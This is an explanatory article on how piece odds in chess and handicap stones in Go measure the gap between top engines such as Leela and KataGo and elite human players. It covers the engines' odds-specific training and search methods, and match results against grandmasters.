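# Piece odds in chess and handicap stones in Go: how large a head start the best engines can give elite players

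## What odds and handicap stones are, and how they measure a gap in strength

Piece odds in chess and handicap stones in Go are head starts that a stronger player gives a weaker one so that both have a real chance of winning. In chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and in Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Chess masters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often gave odds, largely to tempt amateurs into playing for money. The odds also served as a rating system, in which a "rook player" was an amateur who needed an extra rook to compete with a master. Serious chess players later dropped the custom, but Go players kept it, and perhaps half of all Go games still start with a handicap.

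Odds now have a new use, which is to measure how much stronger engines, the programs that play these games, are than humans. The best engines win nearly every even game against any human, so the score gives little information about the size of the gap. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 might be much stronger than the opponent or vastly stronger. If that player starts without a knight, the opponent may win some games. The head start at which the two sides score equally is the break-even handicap, and its size is a measure of the gap in strength.

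Most of the chess evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. Since November 2023, its developers have run odds-giving bots on Lichess, a free chess server where anyone can challenge them. The corresponding engine in Go is KataGo, which is also open-source and uses a neural network. It estimates how many points a player is ahead, as well as who is likely to win.

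### Piece odds

At knight odds the engine usually plays White, so it moves first despite being a piece down. If the human gets the first move as well as the extra piece, the handicap is called "odds and move". Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a guide to the bots' starting positions, puts the difference between playing White and Black at roughly 100 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That is more than the first move is worth in ordinary chess.

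Playing without the b1 knight, on the queen's side, is a slightly larger handicap for White than playing without the g1 knight, on the king's side. White's most natural opening move is to push the king's pawn two squares. Without the b1 knight, Black can respond by offering a pawn exchange in the centre and recapturing with the queen, because White has no knight to bring to c3 and chase the queen off. White's usual openings still work without the g1 knight. Matches at knight odds often alternate between the two handicaps.

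Other odds follow similar practical rules. In rook odds, the engine gives up its queenside rook so that it can still castle kingside. The Leela bots give up both bishops or neither, because a lone bishop reaches squares of only one colour and its side has to distort its pawns to cover the rest. They give up no pawns, since a missing pawn can open lines and speed up the engine's development, which offsets part of the handicap. In queen for knight, the engine starts without its queen and the human without the queenside knight. The largest odds offered are a queen and both rooks. As a rough guide to the size of each handicap, the developers count a knight as 3 points, a rook as 4.6, the pair of bishops as 7 and a queen as 9.

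### Handicap stones and komi

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points called komi (6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules, 7.5 under Chinese rules). In a handicap game, Black starts with two to nine stones on the board, traditionally on the nine marked "star points", and White makes the first move. Komi is reduced to half a point, only to prevent ties.

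The smallest handicap is called one stone, but Black gets no extra stone. Black just moves first and pays no komi. The Go blogger antti (2020), in *Table*, points out that this is worth only half a stone. If Black passes on the first move of an even game, White becomes the first player, and to fully reverse their positions, the 6.5 points of komi must go to Black instead of White, a swing of 13 points. A whole extra move is therefore worth about 13 points, and dropping komi gives Black 6.5 of them. By the same reasoning, a nine-stone handicap is worth eight and a half stones.

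For the larger handicaps antti looked for the komi at which KataGo rated each starting position as even:

| Handicap stones | Value in points | Added by the last stone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | |
| 3 | 35 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 64 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 15.5 |
| 7 | 92 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 108 | 16 |
| 9 | 122.5 | 14.5 |

The steps are fairly even, so stones measure a gap in strength more regularly than chess pieces, where the next size up from a knight may be a rook. The table's figures for the largest handicaps may be unreliable, because KataGo had little training on positions with many handicap stones. Its direct estimate for nine stones was 110.7 points, but the table has a higher figure because the engine still rated White as behind when antti gave White a komi of 110. A reader of the post recalled a 1969 book in which professionals played the position out, giving an estimate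 of about 140 points. For two or three stones, the range that matters most for professionals, 13 to 15 points a stone is a reasonable figure.

### From a score to a rating

The Elo system turns rating differences into expected scores, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

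A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives this formula as a close approximation to them. To earn the highest title, grandmaster, a player must have reached a FIDE rating of 2500 at some point. Magnus Carlsen holds the record, 2882.

The formula also shows why lopsided scores are a poor measure of a rating gap. A lead of 800 rating points predicts a score of 99.0 from 100 games, and a lead of 1,200 predicts 99.9, so one lucky draw would make the two hard to tell apart. In FIDE's tables (2023), moving from a 50% score to 51% changes the implied rating difference by 7 points, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 88. For a perfect score the difference is "necessarily indeterminate", and FIDE enters a notional 800.

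Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference that a score p implies: D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Adding D to the average rating of the opponents gives a performance rating. Suppose an engine playing without a knight scores 75% against opponents who average 2500. The ratio p / (1 − p) is 3, its logarithm is 0.477, and D comes to 191, for a performance rating of about 2691. (FIDE's table has 193 for the same score.)

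The performance rating of 2691 measures the engine playing without a knight, and the engine would perform far higher with all its pieces. An opponent rated 2691 would be expected to score 50% against the handicapped engine, so the rating also estimates how strong a human has to be to break even. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives a real example from November 2025, in which Leela played without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71%. That score corresponds to a performance rating of 2321, which is 155 points above the opponents' average.

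### Why a handicap has no fixed Elo value

How many Elo points a knight is worth depends partly on the weaker player's level. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the Leela bots, once estimated its value at around 1,000 points when the player receiving the knight is about international master strength (one title below grandmaster), and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Beginners give pieces away so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters. The Leela guide's rule of thumb, 70 Elo of performance per point of material, would make a knight worth only 210, but that rule has to cover handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks.

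The clock matters at least as much. More time helps the human find the simplifying moves that turn extra material into a win, and Leela Chess Zero reported queen odds performances from 2000 to 2700 depending on the time control. During a prize challenge at queen for knight, the organisers added one second per move to three-minute games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records performances more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds, although most of the slower games came after the players had practised at the faster ones. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman thought the right handicap for the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was a rook at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and a knight at ten minutes plus five. Another forum member doubted that anyone could gain so much from the extra minutes.

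The Jerusalem post similarly compares blitz with slow, classical chess. Leela's rook-odds performance rating was 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The post attributes the gap of about 600 points to the time control. The stronger opposition in blitz probably contributed too, because the same post reports that the bot's performance rose with its opponents' ratings, reaching 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem. The bot is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players take the draw instead of playing on as stronger players do.

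Those settings are a third variable. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, the first knight-odds bot used a feature called contempt, which steers the engine towards complications based on an assumed strength of 2800 for the human and 3300 for the bot. Later versions added odds networks, which are neural networks trained on games that start a piece down. These changes have raised the break-even point considerably. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early queen-for-knight bot at about 2250 in rapid games. By March 2026, Kaufman thought 2800 was a fair blitz rating for its successor, which gave the same odds. Some of that difference comes from comparing rapid with blitz.

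A gap measured in rating points also depends on the rating scale. The Leela Chess Zero project calculated four performance ratings from one set of queen-for-knight games: 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2614 on its classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com, the largest commercial server. They differ because the opponents' ratings came from different lists. Readers can therefore misjudge a break-even rating by more than 400 points if its scale isn't named. Lichess, which uses a newer rating system called Glicko-2, advises against comparing ratings across servers because a rating only ranks a player within one pool.

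### What it means to win from a lost position

A chess position a knight down with no compensation is lost against perfect play. Nobody has proved this by working through every continuation, but no strong player doubts it. Perfect play, in the strict sense, can't help the side giving odds choose a move, because every move loses and all losing moves count as equal. To win, the engine needs moves that a human is likely to answer badly.

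The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player gains nothing against an opponent who always picks rock. Always picking paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices. Leela takes the second approach when it gives odds, and an equally strong opponent would punish it. It retreats pieces to avoid exchanges even when this makes its position objectively worse, and it heads for pawn structures that few humans have studied.

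Humans mostly don't play perfectly, and the margin for error is thin. On Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with those of the engine Stockfish, no one in Jerusalem won a game from a rook up with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. So when an engine beats a master from a lost position, the result is evidence of how often masters err under that kind of pressure and on that clock. A handicap score does not measure how far the engine itself falls short of perfect play. The same is true in Go, where White begins a two-stone game about 20 points behind and can catch up only through Black's mistakes.

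### How far to trust each kind of game

Games between programs are the easiest evidence to gather. Developers can test an odds-giving engine against a program that imitates human play in as many games as they like, which lets them detect small improvements. But the results are only as reliable a guide to games against people as the imitation is accurate. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman reported that a new network had gained about 100 Elo, "at least against human-simulating bots". Human players can also study their losses and adjust before playing again, which a simulated player doesn't do.

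Arranged matches, such as the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo's 2026 Go match against KataGo, have known opponents, an agreed clock and usually some money at stake, but they have few games, so their results are imprecise. Leela scored 71% in the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem. If those games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the score is about 58% to 84%, which corresponds to a performance rating between roughly 2220 and 2460. The opponents' ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, an age at which real strength tends to be higher than the official rating.

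A prize challenge can collect hundreds of games from strong players who are trying hard, but the players enter by choice and the rules affect how they play. The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first titled player to finish 30 consecutive games with more wins than losses. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, since the bot would generally allow a repetition while still far behind, but draws did little to win the prize. Players who declined draws and lost may have scored worse than they would have in a match where 50% was a respectable result. But a challenge that stays open until somebody succeeds will eventually record a good run by the best entrant, and that run alone would overstate what players of the same rating can do.

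The Leela odds bots had played more than a million open online games by December 2025, but there is very little control over who is playing, how seriously, or whether they are getting help. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler tallied one month of games by the early knight-odds bot and found a performance rating of 2818 against opponents averaging 2389. The bot scored 92% overall, and at scores that high, a small change in the score makes a large difference to the estimated rating, which here is more than 400 points above the opponents' average. The bot also scored slightly better in rapid games (57 out of 61) than in bullet, the fastest format (472.5 out of 511), although longer games should favour the human. Sixty-one games is a small sample, and the people who chose to play slowly may have been weaker players.

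## Tests between programs: how a chess engine is made to win from a losing position

### Why an ordinary engine gives odds badly

A chess engine chooses its moves by looking ahead through possible continuations, concentrating on the opponent's best reply at each turn. This works well in an even game, because a plan that survives the best reply will also survive the others. But when the engine starts a piece down, every move loses against the best reply. Kaufman (2025) writes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the engine then picks the move that would hold out longest against an opponent like Stockfish.

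That move may be a poor choice against a person. An exchange of equal pieces, for example, leaves the human with fewer dangers to watch for and a larger relative advantage. Kaufman (2025) pointed out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. But an engine that already rates both positions as lost has little reason to avoid the exchange.

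To help Lc0 win from losing positions, its developers changed its evaluation of positions in 2023, retrained its network in 2024 and changed its search in 2025.

### Contempt

Lc0's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. It learned from games against itself, so the estimates apply to two equally strong engines. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced settings that adjust the estimates for other players. One setting is a rating for the players' accuracy, and a lower rating means more mistakes and fewer draws. Another, contempt, is the rating difference between the two sides, and it shifts the estimates towards the stronger one. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares using contempt to telling the engine that the opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for openings with the best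 winning chances.

With contempt on, the bot can give different values to two positions that would both be lost against an equally strong opponent. A simple position stays lost, while a complicated one gives a weaker opponent chances to go wrong. The bot would even sacrifice a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece because, as Sadler put it, creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves.

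The developers set the amount of contempt by trial and error. They first suggested 250 points for knight odds, launched the Lichess bot with 500, and had raised it to 1,000 by December, according to Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (2023). By early 2024 it was back to 450. The Leela Chess Zero project then estimated the bot's strength at knight odds as 2630 FIDE in rapid and 2700 in blitz. Both estimates are for the bot with contempt, so they don't show how much strength contempt added.

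This style of play is a disadvantage against strong engines. Most of the bot's early losses came against full-strength Stockfish. In some of those games Stockfish's operator deliberately gave back the extra piece in the opening, but the results were still mixed. Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, thought that an engine with so much contempt was unlikely to match Stockfish even from a roughly level position.

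Contempt also left the network unchanged, including its initial estimate of which moves to examine, so the developers advised searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions) before relying on the result. The network also had trouble with unfamiliar starting positions. It played reasonably without a rook and a knight but badly without bishops. The Leela Chess Zero project later wrote that it "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence", neglecting the pawn weaknesses that a missing bishop causes.

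### Odds networks

Developers then trained networks on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method for knight odds. The contempt version of Lc0 played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong humans, and the developers used these games to retrain an existing Lc0 network. For queen odds, notune used a network called Maia 1900 to imitate the human player and tested the result against a stronger version, Maia 2200 (*LeelaQueenOdds*). The Maia networks were trained on human games, so they tend to make human mistakes.

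In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman estimated that each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games to train. Starting from scratch would have taken millions. In the same discussion, a developer, lucario6607, said that the two sides never swap colours in these games. The network learns to play a piece down with one colour and to play like a human with the other, which helps the search find moves that people are likely to miss.

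The queen-odds network evaluates its own starting position, without a queen, as completely equal. That estimate is reasonable against the opponents it played in training but badly wrong against a strong engine. notune warns that the network is unlikely to work for ordinary chess.

The new network gained roughly 100 to 150 Elo at queen odds. Kaufman (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, based this estimate largely on one regular opponent, who had scored about 60% against the old version and then scored 41 points in 95 three-minute games against the new one. Kaufman calculated a gain of 110 Elo, but guessed 150 because the player was probably still improving. The uncertainty from 95 games is about 50 Elo either way, but the other regulars' results also fell by about 100 Elo. The gain was somewhat larger against deliberately weakened engines. In December 2025 the developers switched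 to a bigger queen-odds network, which added about 50 Elo in tests against bots.

Training a network for a specific handicap can make up for giving away some extra material. The bot that gives two knights has its own network, while the queen-for-knight bot uses one trained for rook odds. Leela Chess Zero rates two knights as the slightly larger handicap, but by March 2026 the two-knight bot's results were almost as good as the queen-for-knight bot's.

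### Why more search made the play worse

Even with an odds network, the bots played worse if they searched for too long. Lc0's search builds its tree of continuations one position at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of two terms:

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached by playing move a in position s. P is the network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, N(s) counts the visits to all moves in the position, N(s,a) counts the visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so the search gradually relies less on P and more on Q.

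The search picks the opponent's replies by the same rule, from the opponent's point of view. After a few hundred visits it still gives some weight to natural-looking mistakes, but after many thousands it concentrates on the refutation, and the engine stops choosing the trap.

The developers therefore capped the search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives the best limits as around 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Even 20,000 nodes takes only about a second. A forum member complained that the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played his match against Leela at a classical time control, really received a knight plus time odds of 100 to 1. Kaufman replied that more time would have made Leela play worse. He said the bot does well because it doesn't search much deeper than a human is likely to see, so it will try moves that a stronger engine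 would reject.

### Simulated and real grandmasters

The developers chose the node limits by testing against programs, but at knight odds the tests suggested a limit that was too low. The opponents were networks trained to play like grandmasters in fast games, with settings that gave both sides fairly even chances. A limit of 15,000 nodes worked best against them, but the developers settled on 20,000 because too many nodes did less harm than too few. During the Benjamin match they raised the limit to 30,000, and the bot's results against strong humans improved, even in blitz.

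Kaufman didn't know why. Luck may have played a part, since nobody tested the two limits side by side against the same people. Real grandmasters may also see through shallow traps more often than the bots that imitate them. The bots seem better for predicting overall results, since Kaufman reported in July 2025 that giving odds to a 2500-rated human differed little from giving them to a bot that would play level with that human in ordinary chess.

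Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem tournament, argued that the search itself is wrong if searching deeper makes an engine evaluate its position as losing when in practice it is winning. He said a correct search would estimate how likely the opponent is to play each move and calculate the expected result from those probabilities. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for odds games. No one had tried training engines like Stockfish for odds, but Kaufman thought it might help them cope better with depth, even though their type of search assumes best play by the opponent.

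### Search-contempt

A month later the bots switched to search-contempt, a search method that goes part of the way towards Blass's proposal. On the engine's own turns, the search works as before. On the opponent's turns, it follows the ordinary rule up to a set number of visits, then freezes the distribution of visits among the replies. After that it picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

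notune recommends a limit of 40 visits when the queen-odds bot plays White. Suppose that 30 of the first 40 visits went to a natural capture, 6 to a retreat and 4 to a quiet move that refutes the engine's idea. The search will then treat the refutation as a 10% chance, even if 10,000 further visits confirm that it wins. The engine can calculate its own side of the trap deeply without also making the opponent stronger.

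Joshi gives an example from ordinary chess, with the limit set at 5 visits. In a level position, the normal search preferred a rook move that kept the game level, while search-contempt chose a pawn push. The network first estimated the position after the push at 0.004 on a scale from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Its true value was about −0.82, so the push is a good move only if the opponent also misjudges the position.

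To test the idea at queen odds, Joshi had each search play the same fixed opponent at three node counts:

| Nodes per move | Wins with the older search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The older search did best at 800 nodes and then declined, while search-contempt kept improving with more nodes. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are. If they count draws as half a win, search-contempt at 20,000 nodes was about 370 Elo better than the older search at its best. Joshi reports that the odds bots gained about 150 Elo against humans online, and notune puts the gain at 200 for queen odds. The settings weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that a large gain against one program may be much smaller against people.

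Kaufman (2025) announced the change on 27 February in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* and reported substantial improvements against bots at all four handicaps. Lucario6607 later refined the method because a low visit limit sometimes led to blunders. The newer version divides its effort between an ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders, and the frozen replies, whose share grows as the search continues. Another update lets the bot search more nodes once its position is no longer lost, when tricks are less necessary.

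According to lucario6607, an engine that searches long enough still refutes its own traps and stops setting them. The probabilities come from the odds network's own brief search, not from a model of human play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that the bots train against Maia but don't use it when choosing moves. The same post suggests that a bot could study a particular player's past games and target that player's usual mistakes.

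### The "brains beat brawn" experiment

Before the odds bots existed, the blogger titotal used an ordinary engine to try to measure how much material offsets a difference in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played Stockfish 14 at the highest level on Lichess, where it had one second per move. titotal's Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 FIDE. Stockfish's rating was an estimated 3549, so the Elo formula gave titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game.

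At queen odds titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. On the usual point count, the human starts ahead by 39 points to 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights makes it 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the score was about even over a handful of games. At rook odds titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to get a win. At knight odds titotal lost every game.

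titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. The target was an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that the details of a conflict between humans and a far more intelligent AI hardly matter because the weaker side can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can beat Stockfish with an extra queen, while granting that chess says little about what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict.

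A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong wrote that the queen-odds bot was far better than Stockfish at these odds and that it "severely undermined" the post's main empirical result. At the end of 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project gave the bot a rating range that started at 2000. Even at that rating, the Elo formula gives a 1600-rated player an expected score of 9% against the bot, whereas titotal had won 90% against Stockfish.

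titotal's general claim survives, because some handicap is still too large for any engine. One near-beginner, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, lost repeatedly to the bot at queen odds but eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The experiment went wrong in treating Stockfish's results as the limit of what a superhuman player could do.

Another commenter gave two possible reasons for Stockfish's weakness at odds: it had no training on positions that start a queen down, and it doesn't try to exploit weaker play. Lc0's development suggests that both matter. Contempt and search-contempt helped by changing what the engine assumes about its opponent, while it had trouble with missing bishops because the positions were unfamiliar. Odds networks address both problems, so their gain doesn't show which matters more.

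The head start an engine can give therefore depends on both its strength and whether its developers built it to give one. An ordinary engine's break-even handicap is only a lower limit on what an equally strong engine could give with the right training. The same is true of KataGo's, since KataGo has had no comparable training against programs that imitate human players.

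## Chess games against masters and grandmasters

The table lists the main games between odds-giving engines and human players. Results are given from the human's side as wins (+), draws (=) and losses (−), followed by the human's points and the engine's. The engine was Komodo in the first two rows and Leela in the rest.

| Date | Human player | FIDE rating | Odds | Time control | Human's result | Points, human–engine |
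|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | grandmaster | Knight | 15' | | 5–1 |
| Before November 2024 | Grandmasters, three matches | | Knight | 15'+10" | +10 =8 −3 | 14–7 |
| March 2024 | David Navara | about 2690 | Knight | 3'+2" and others | +6 =2 −2 | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | grandmaster | Knight | 15'+10" | +2 =2 −14 | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | 2687 | Knight | 10'+5", then mostly 3'+2" | +1 =7 −6 | 4.5–9.5 |
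| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | 2473 | Knight | 60'+30" | +2 =5 −1 | 4.5–3.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | world top 3 | Knight | 3'+2" | +1 =2 −13 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | world top 3 | Rook | 3'+2" | +2 =5 −7 | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | 2166 on average | Rook | 90'+30" | +5 =8 −18 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | over 2700 (blitz) | Queen for knight | 3'+1" | | 20–14 |

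### Knight odds, from Komodo to Leela

Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat Komodo 5-1 at knight odds in 2020, although many experts had expected the engine to win easily, according to Doggers in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. The experts had some reason to expect this. Smerdon's *Man vs Machine in the Time of COVID* lists two informal games as the closest precedents, in which a slightly weaker Komodo had given up a knight for a pawn. Nakamura escaped with a draw by repetition, and the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave did much worse. Komodo also had good hardware for the Smerdon match, a 32-core machine that cost about $7,000, according to Smerdon's *Komodo vs Smerdon*. Smerdon won even though he gave the extra piece back almost immediately in the first game, a blunder he called horrible in *Knight Slays Dragon*.

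A later version, Komodo Dragon, did better. According to Marcogio9, it scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses across three matches against grandmasters, the best result by any engine up to then at knight odds with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. It took a third of the points, a performance about 120 Elo below its opponents' average rating.

In Leela's first match, the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat the contempt version 7–3. Nine months later the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, lost 9.5–4.5 to a version with an odds network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also gives the scores for the 3'+2" games alone, which allow a fairer comparison. Navara scored 4.5 points in 6 games and Liang scored 2 in 10. These scores imply that the engine improved by about 430 Elo points, but an estimate from 16 games is very rough. Retraining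 gained only 100 to 150 points at queen odds, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

Liang did well at longer time controls. Under the rules set out beforehand in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024), the first player to win six games would win the match, and Liang could ask for a new time control after every two games. The match began at 10'+5". Liang won one and drew three of the four games played at time controls other than 3'+2". All six of Leela's wins came at 3'+2".

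Two other short series from late 2024 had very different results. Leela scored 83% in 18 unofficial games against the American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. An anonymous Israeli grandmaster drew 4.5–4.5 with it at 15 minutes plus 5 seconds. Kaufman first reported the second score as a narrow loss, but Blass corrected it after checking the games, one of which was blitz.

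Leela's match with Joel Benjamin in January 2025 was the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical time control. Benjamin, a former US champion, had advised IBM on Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and had played earlier odds matches against the engines Rybka and Komodo. He won the first two games and drew the third. The developers then raised the node limit, and Leela won one of the last five games and drew four. Leela drew the final game from a lost endgame, and Benjamin won the match 4.5–3.5. Kaufman reported that Leela scored evenly without the g1 knight but struggled without the b1 knight.

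Leela's score against Benjamin gives a performance rating of about 2430, give or take more than 100 points. The games were played a month before Leela switched to search-contempt, which added perhaps 150 points to its strength against humans online. If that gain carries over to classical games, the break-even rating would now be closer to 2600.

### Blitz against the world's best

The day after the Benjamin match, Fabiano Caruana, then second on FIDE's rating list, played nine blitz games against the same bot at 3'+2" and lost 8.5–0.5. The bot had narrowly lost to the lower-rated Benjamin (2473), who had an hour on the clock.

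Caruana's result was typical. By May 2025, players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 blitz games against the current knight-odds bot, without a win. Hikaru Nakamura then won the first of his 16 games but lost 13 of the other 15, including ten in a row. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes him as saying, "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." He had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win.

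The 14–2 score probably overstates the gap a little. Nakamura was talking to an audience during the games and hadn't prepared openings. Kaufman also thought Nakamura resigned some games early because a long fight for a draw wouldn't bring the second win any closer. He guessed that a player who wanted every half point might have lost 13–3. The bot played every game without its g1 knight, the smaller of the two knight handicaps. Even a 13–3 defeat would put the bot about 250 rating points ahead.

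Nakamura went on to draw a bullet match at queen odds and then tried rook odds in blitz, expecting the larger handicap to make a big difference. He lost again, 9.5–4.5, although he had White, and so the first move as well as the extra rook, in 8 of the 14 games. His score rose from 12.5% to 32%, an improvement of about 210 rating points, but some of that came from the extra games with White. Kaufman mentions that the bot's computer had a faster graphics card by then, but he expected this to help only modestly.

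Other elite players gained more from the larger handicap. The Leela Chess Zero project collected 59 games, mostly at 3'+2", between the rook-odds bot and identified grandmasters from the top 50. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, and they scored 9 wins, 11 draws and 39 losses, or about 25%. The corresponding score at knight odds was 4%. An extra rook still isn't enough for most elite grandmasters at this speed.

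### Rook odds at a classical time control

The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 tested rook odds with far more time and weaker players. Blass paid part of the cost, as he had for an earlier event in which Komodo gave knight odds. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played two rounds at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with cash prizes for wins and draws. Playing in a club made it hard to get computer help, and the prizes gave the players a reason to try. They generally used real boards and entered their moves on Lichess only when they were ready. One player was about to force a draw by repetition but entered a wrong move, and the organisers scored the game as a draw.

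Leela ran on two of Kaufman's home computers, one of which handled up to 12 games at once. The rook-odds players had ratings from about 1900 to 2463, the highest being that of the international master Yannay Ben Ari. Leela scored 22–9 in the 31 rook-odds games, a performance rating of 2321. Against players with at least a national master title, it won 9 games, drew 5 and lost 3.

The pairings slightly favoured Leela in this count, because players who beat it at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds for the second instead of playing another game at rook odds. However, only two players moved up, and the young field was probably underrated, which works against Leela.

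The five human wins were of high quality. The players simplified into winning endgames, though one needed a long time to convert a queen against a rook. Leela's wins came from deep tactical complications, which masters can usually work out given enough time. It kept creating them until the player overlooked something or ran short of time. After one serious error had made the game close, smaller errors usually decided it.

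The event also included two games at knight odds, against Ben Ari and a player rated 2081, and Leela won both. At two-knight odds, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. In one of the draws, the computer crashed in a drawn position that the human would probably have gone on to lose. Counting that game as a win for Leela raises the rating to 1813. Three of the five games were against 12- and 13-year-olds, and Kaufman suspects that the break-even rating against established adults is closer to 2000.

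### Why the clock matters so much

Extra time helped only the human in these matches, because the node limit kept Leela moving at blitz speed or faster even when the human had 90 minutes. In an ordinary engine match, both sides play better with more time.

The human also has to stay accurate for a long time. In the 2026 queen-for-knight challenge, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Over 70 moves, a player with three minutes has 2.6 seconds per move, or 3.6 with a one-second increment and 4.6 with a two-second increment. With 90 minutes and a 30-second increment, the player has about 107 seconds per move, enough to check most moves for a tactical trick before playing them.

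Leela's performance at rook odds was almost 600 points higher in blitz than in Jerusalem. Kaufman puts the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical chess at about 500 points, and concluded that odds widen it. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference falls to 492 points if the blitz figure (2909) is compared with Leela's performance against only the titled players in Jerusalem (2417). Those players were still much weaker than the blitz opponents, but they make a closer comparison than the whole field.

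Kaufman's estimate of the value of thinking time gives a similar number. In the discussion of Nakamura's games, he put three times as much time at roughly 200 points. Over 70 moves, a player at 90'+30" has about 23 times as much time as one at 3'+2", which is nearly three triplings, or about 570 points. Both methods are rough, but by either one the time control can be worth several hundred points, at least as much as the difference between knight and rook odds.

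### Queen for knight and two knights

Kaufman ran the queen-for-knight prize challenge in March 2026. Leela played White, and players needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had to play their 30 games within 16 hours. At first they could choose time controls of 3'+0", 2'+1" or 1'+2". After 300 games, most of them against international masters, Leela had scored over 86%, and Kaufman also allowed 3'+1". The Polish international master Kacper Drozdowski made the best early attempt, scoring 8 points out of 30.

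Almost everyone switched to the slower games. Grandmasters, international masters and one well-known national master played more than 400 of them. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster, won the prize after a losing first day, finishing with 20 points to Leela's 14. The international master Felix Xie came next, with 25 points to Leela's 32. Two other international masters scored around 30%, and everyone else, including the grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell, scored well below that. The Leela Chess Zero project reported no suspected cheating.

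Xiong's win is in line with the bot's other results. Its performance rating at 3'+1" was 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, so a player rated 2700 should score about 66% against it. Xiong scored 59%, including the bad first day. Practice probably helped too, since Xiong said that many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had been useful preparation. Leela often steered for closed positions where the human could only make progress by giving back material. Players who did so often failed to win the resulting endgames, despite still having an extra piece.

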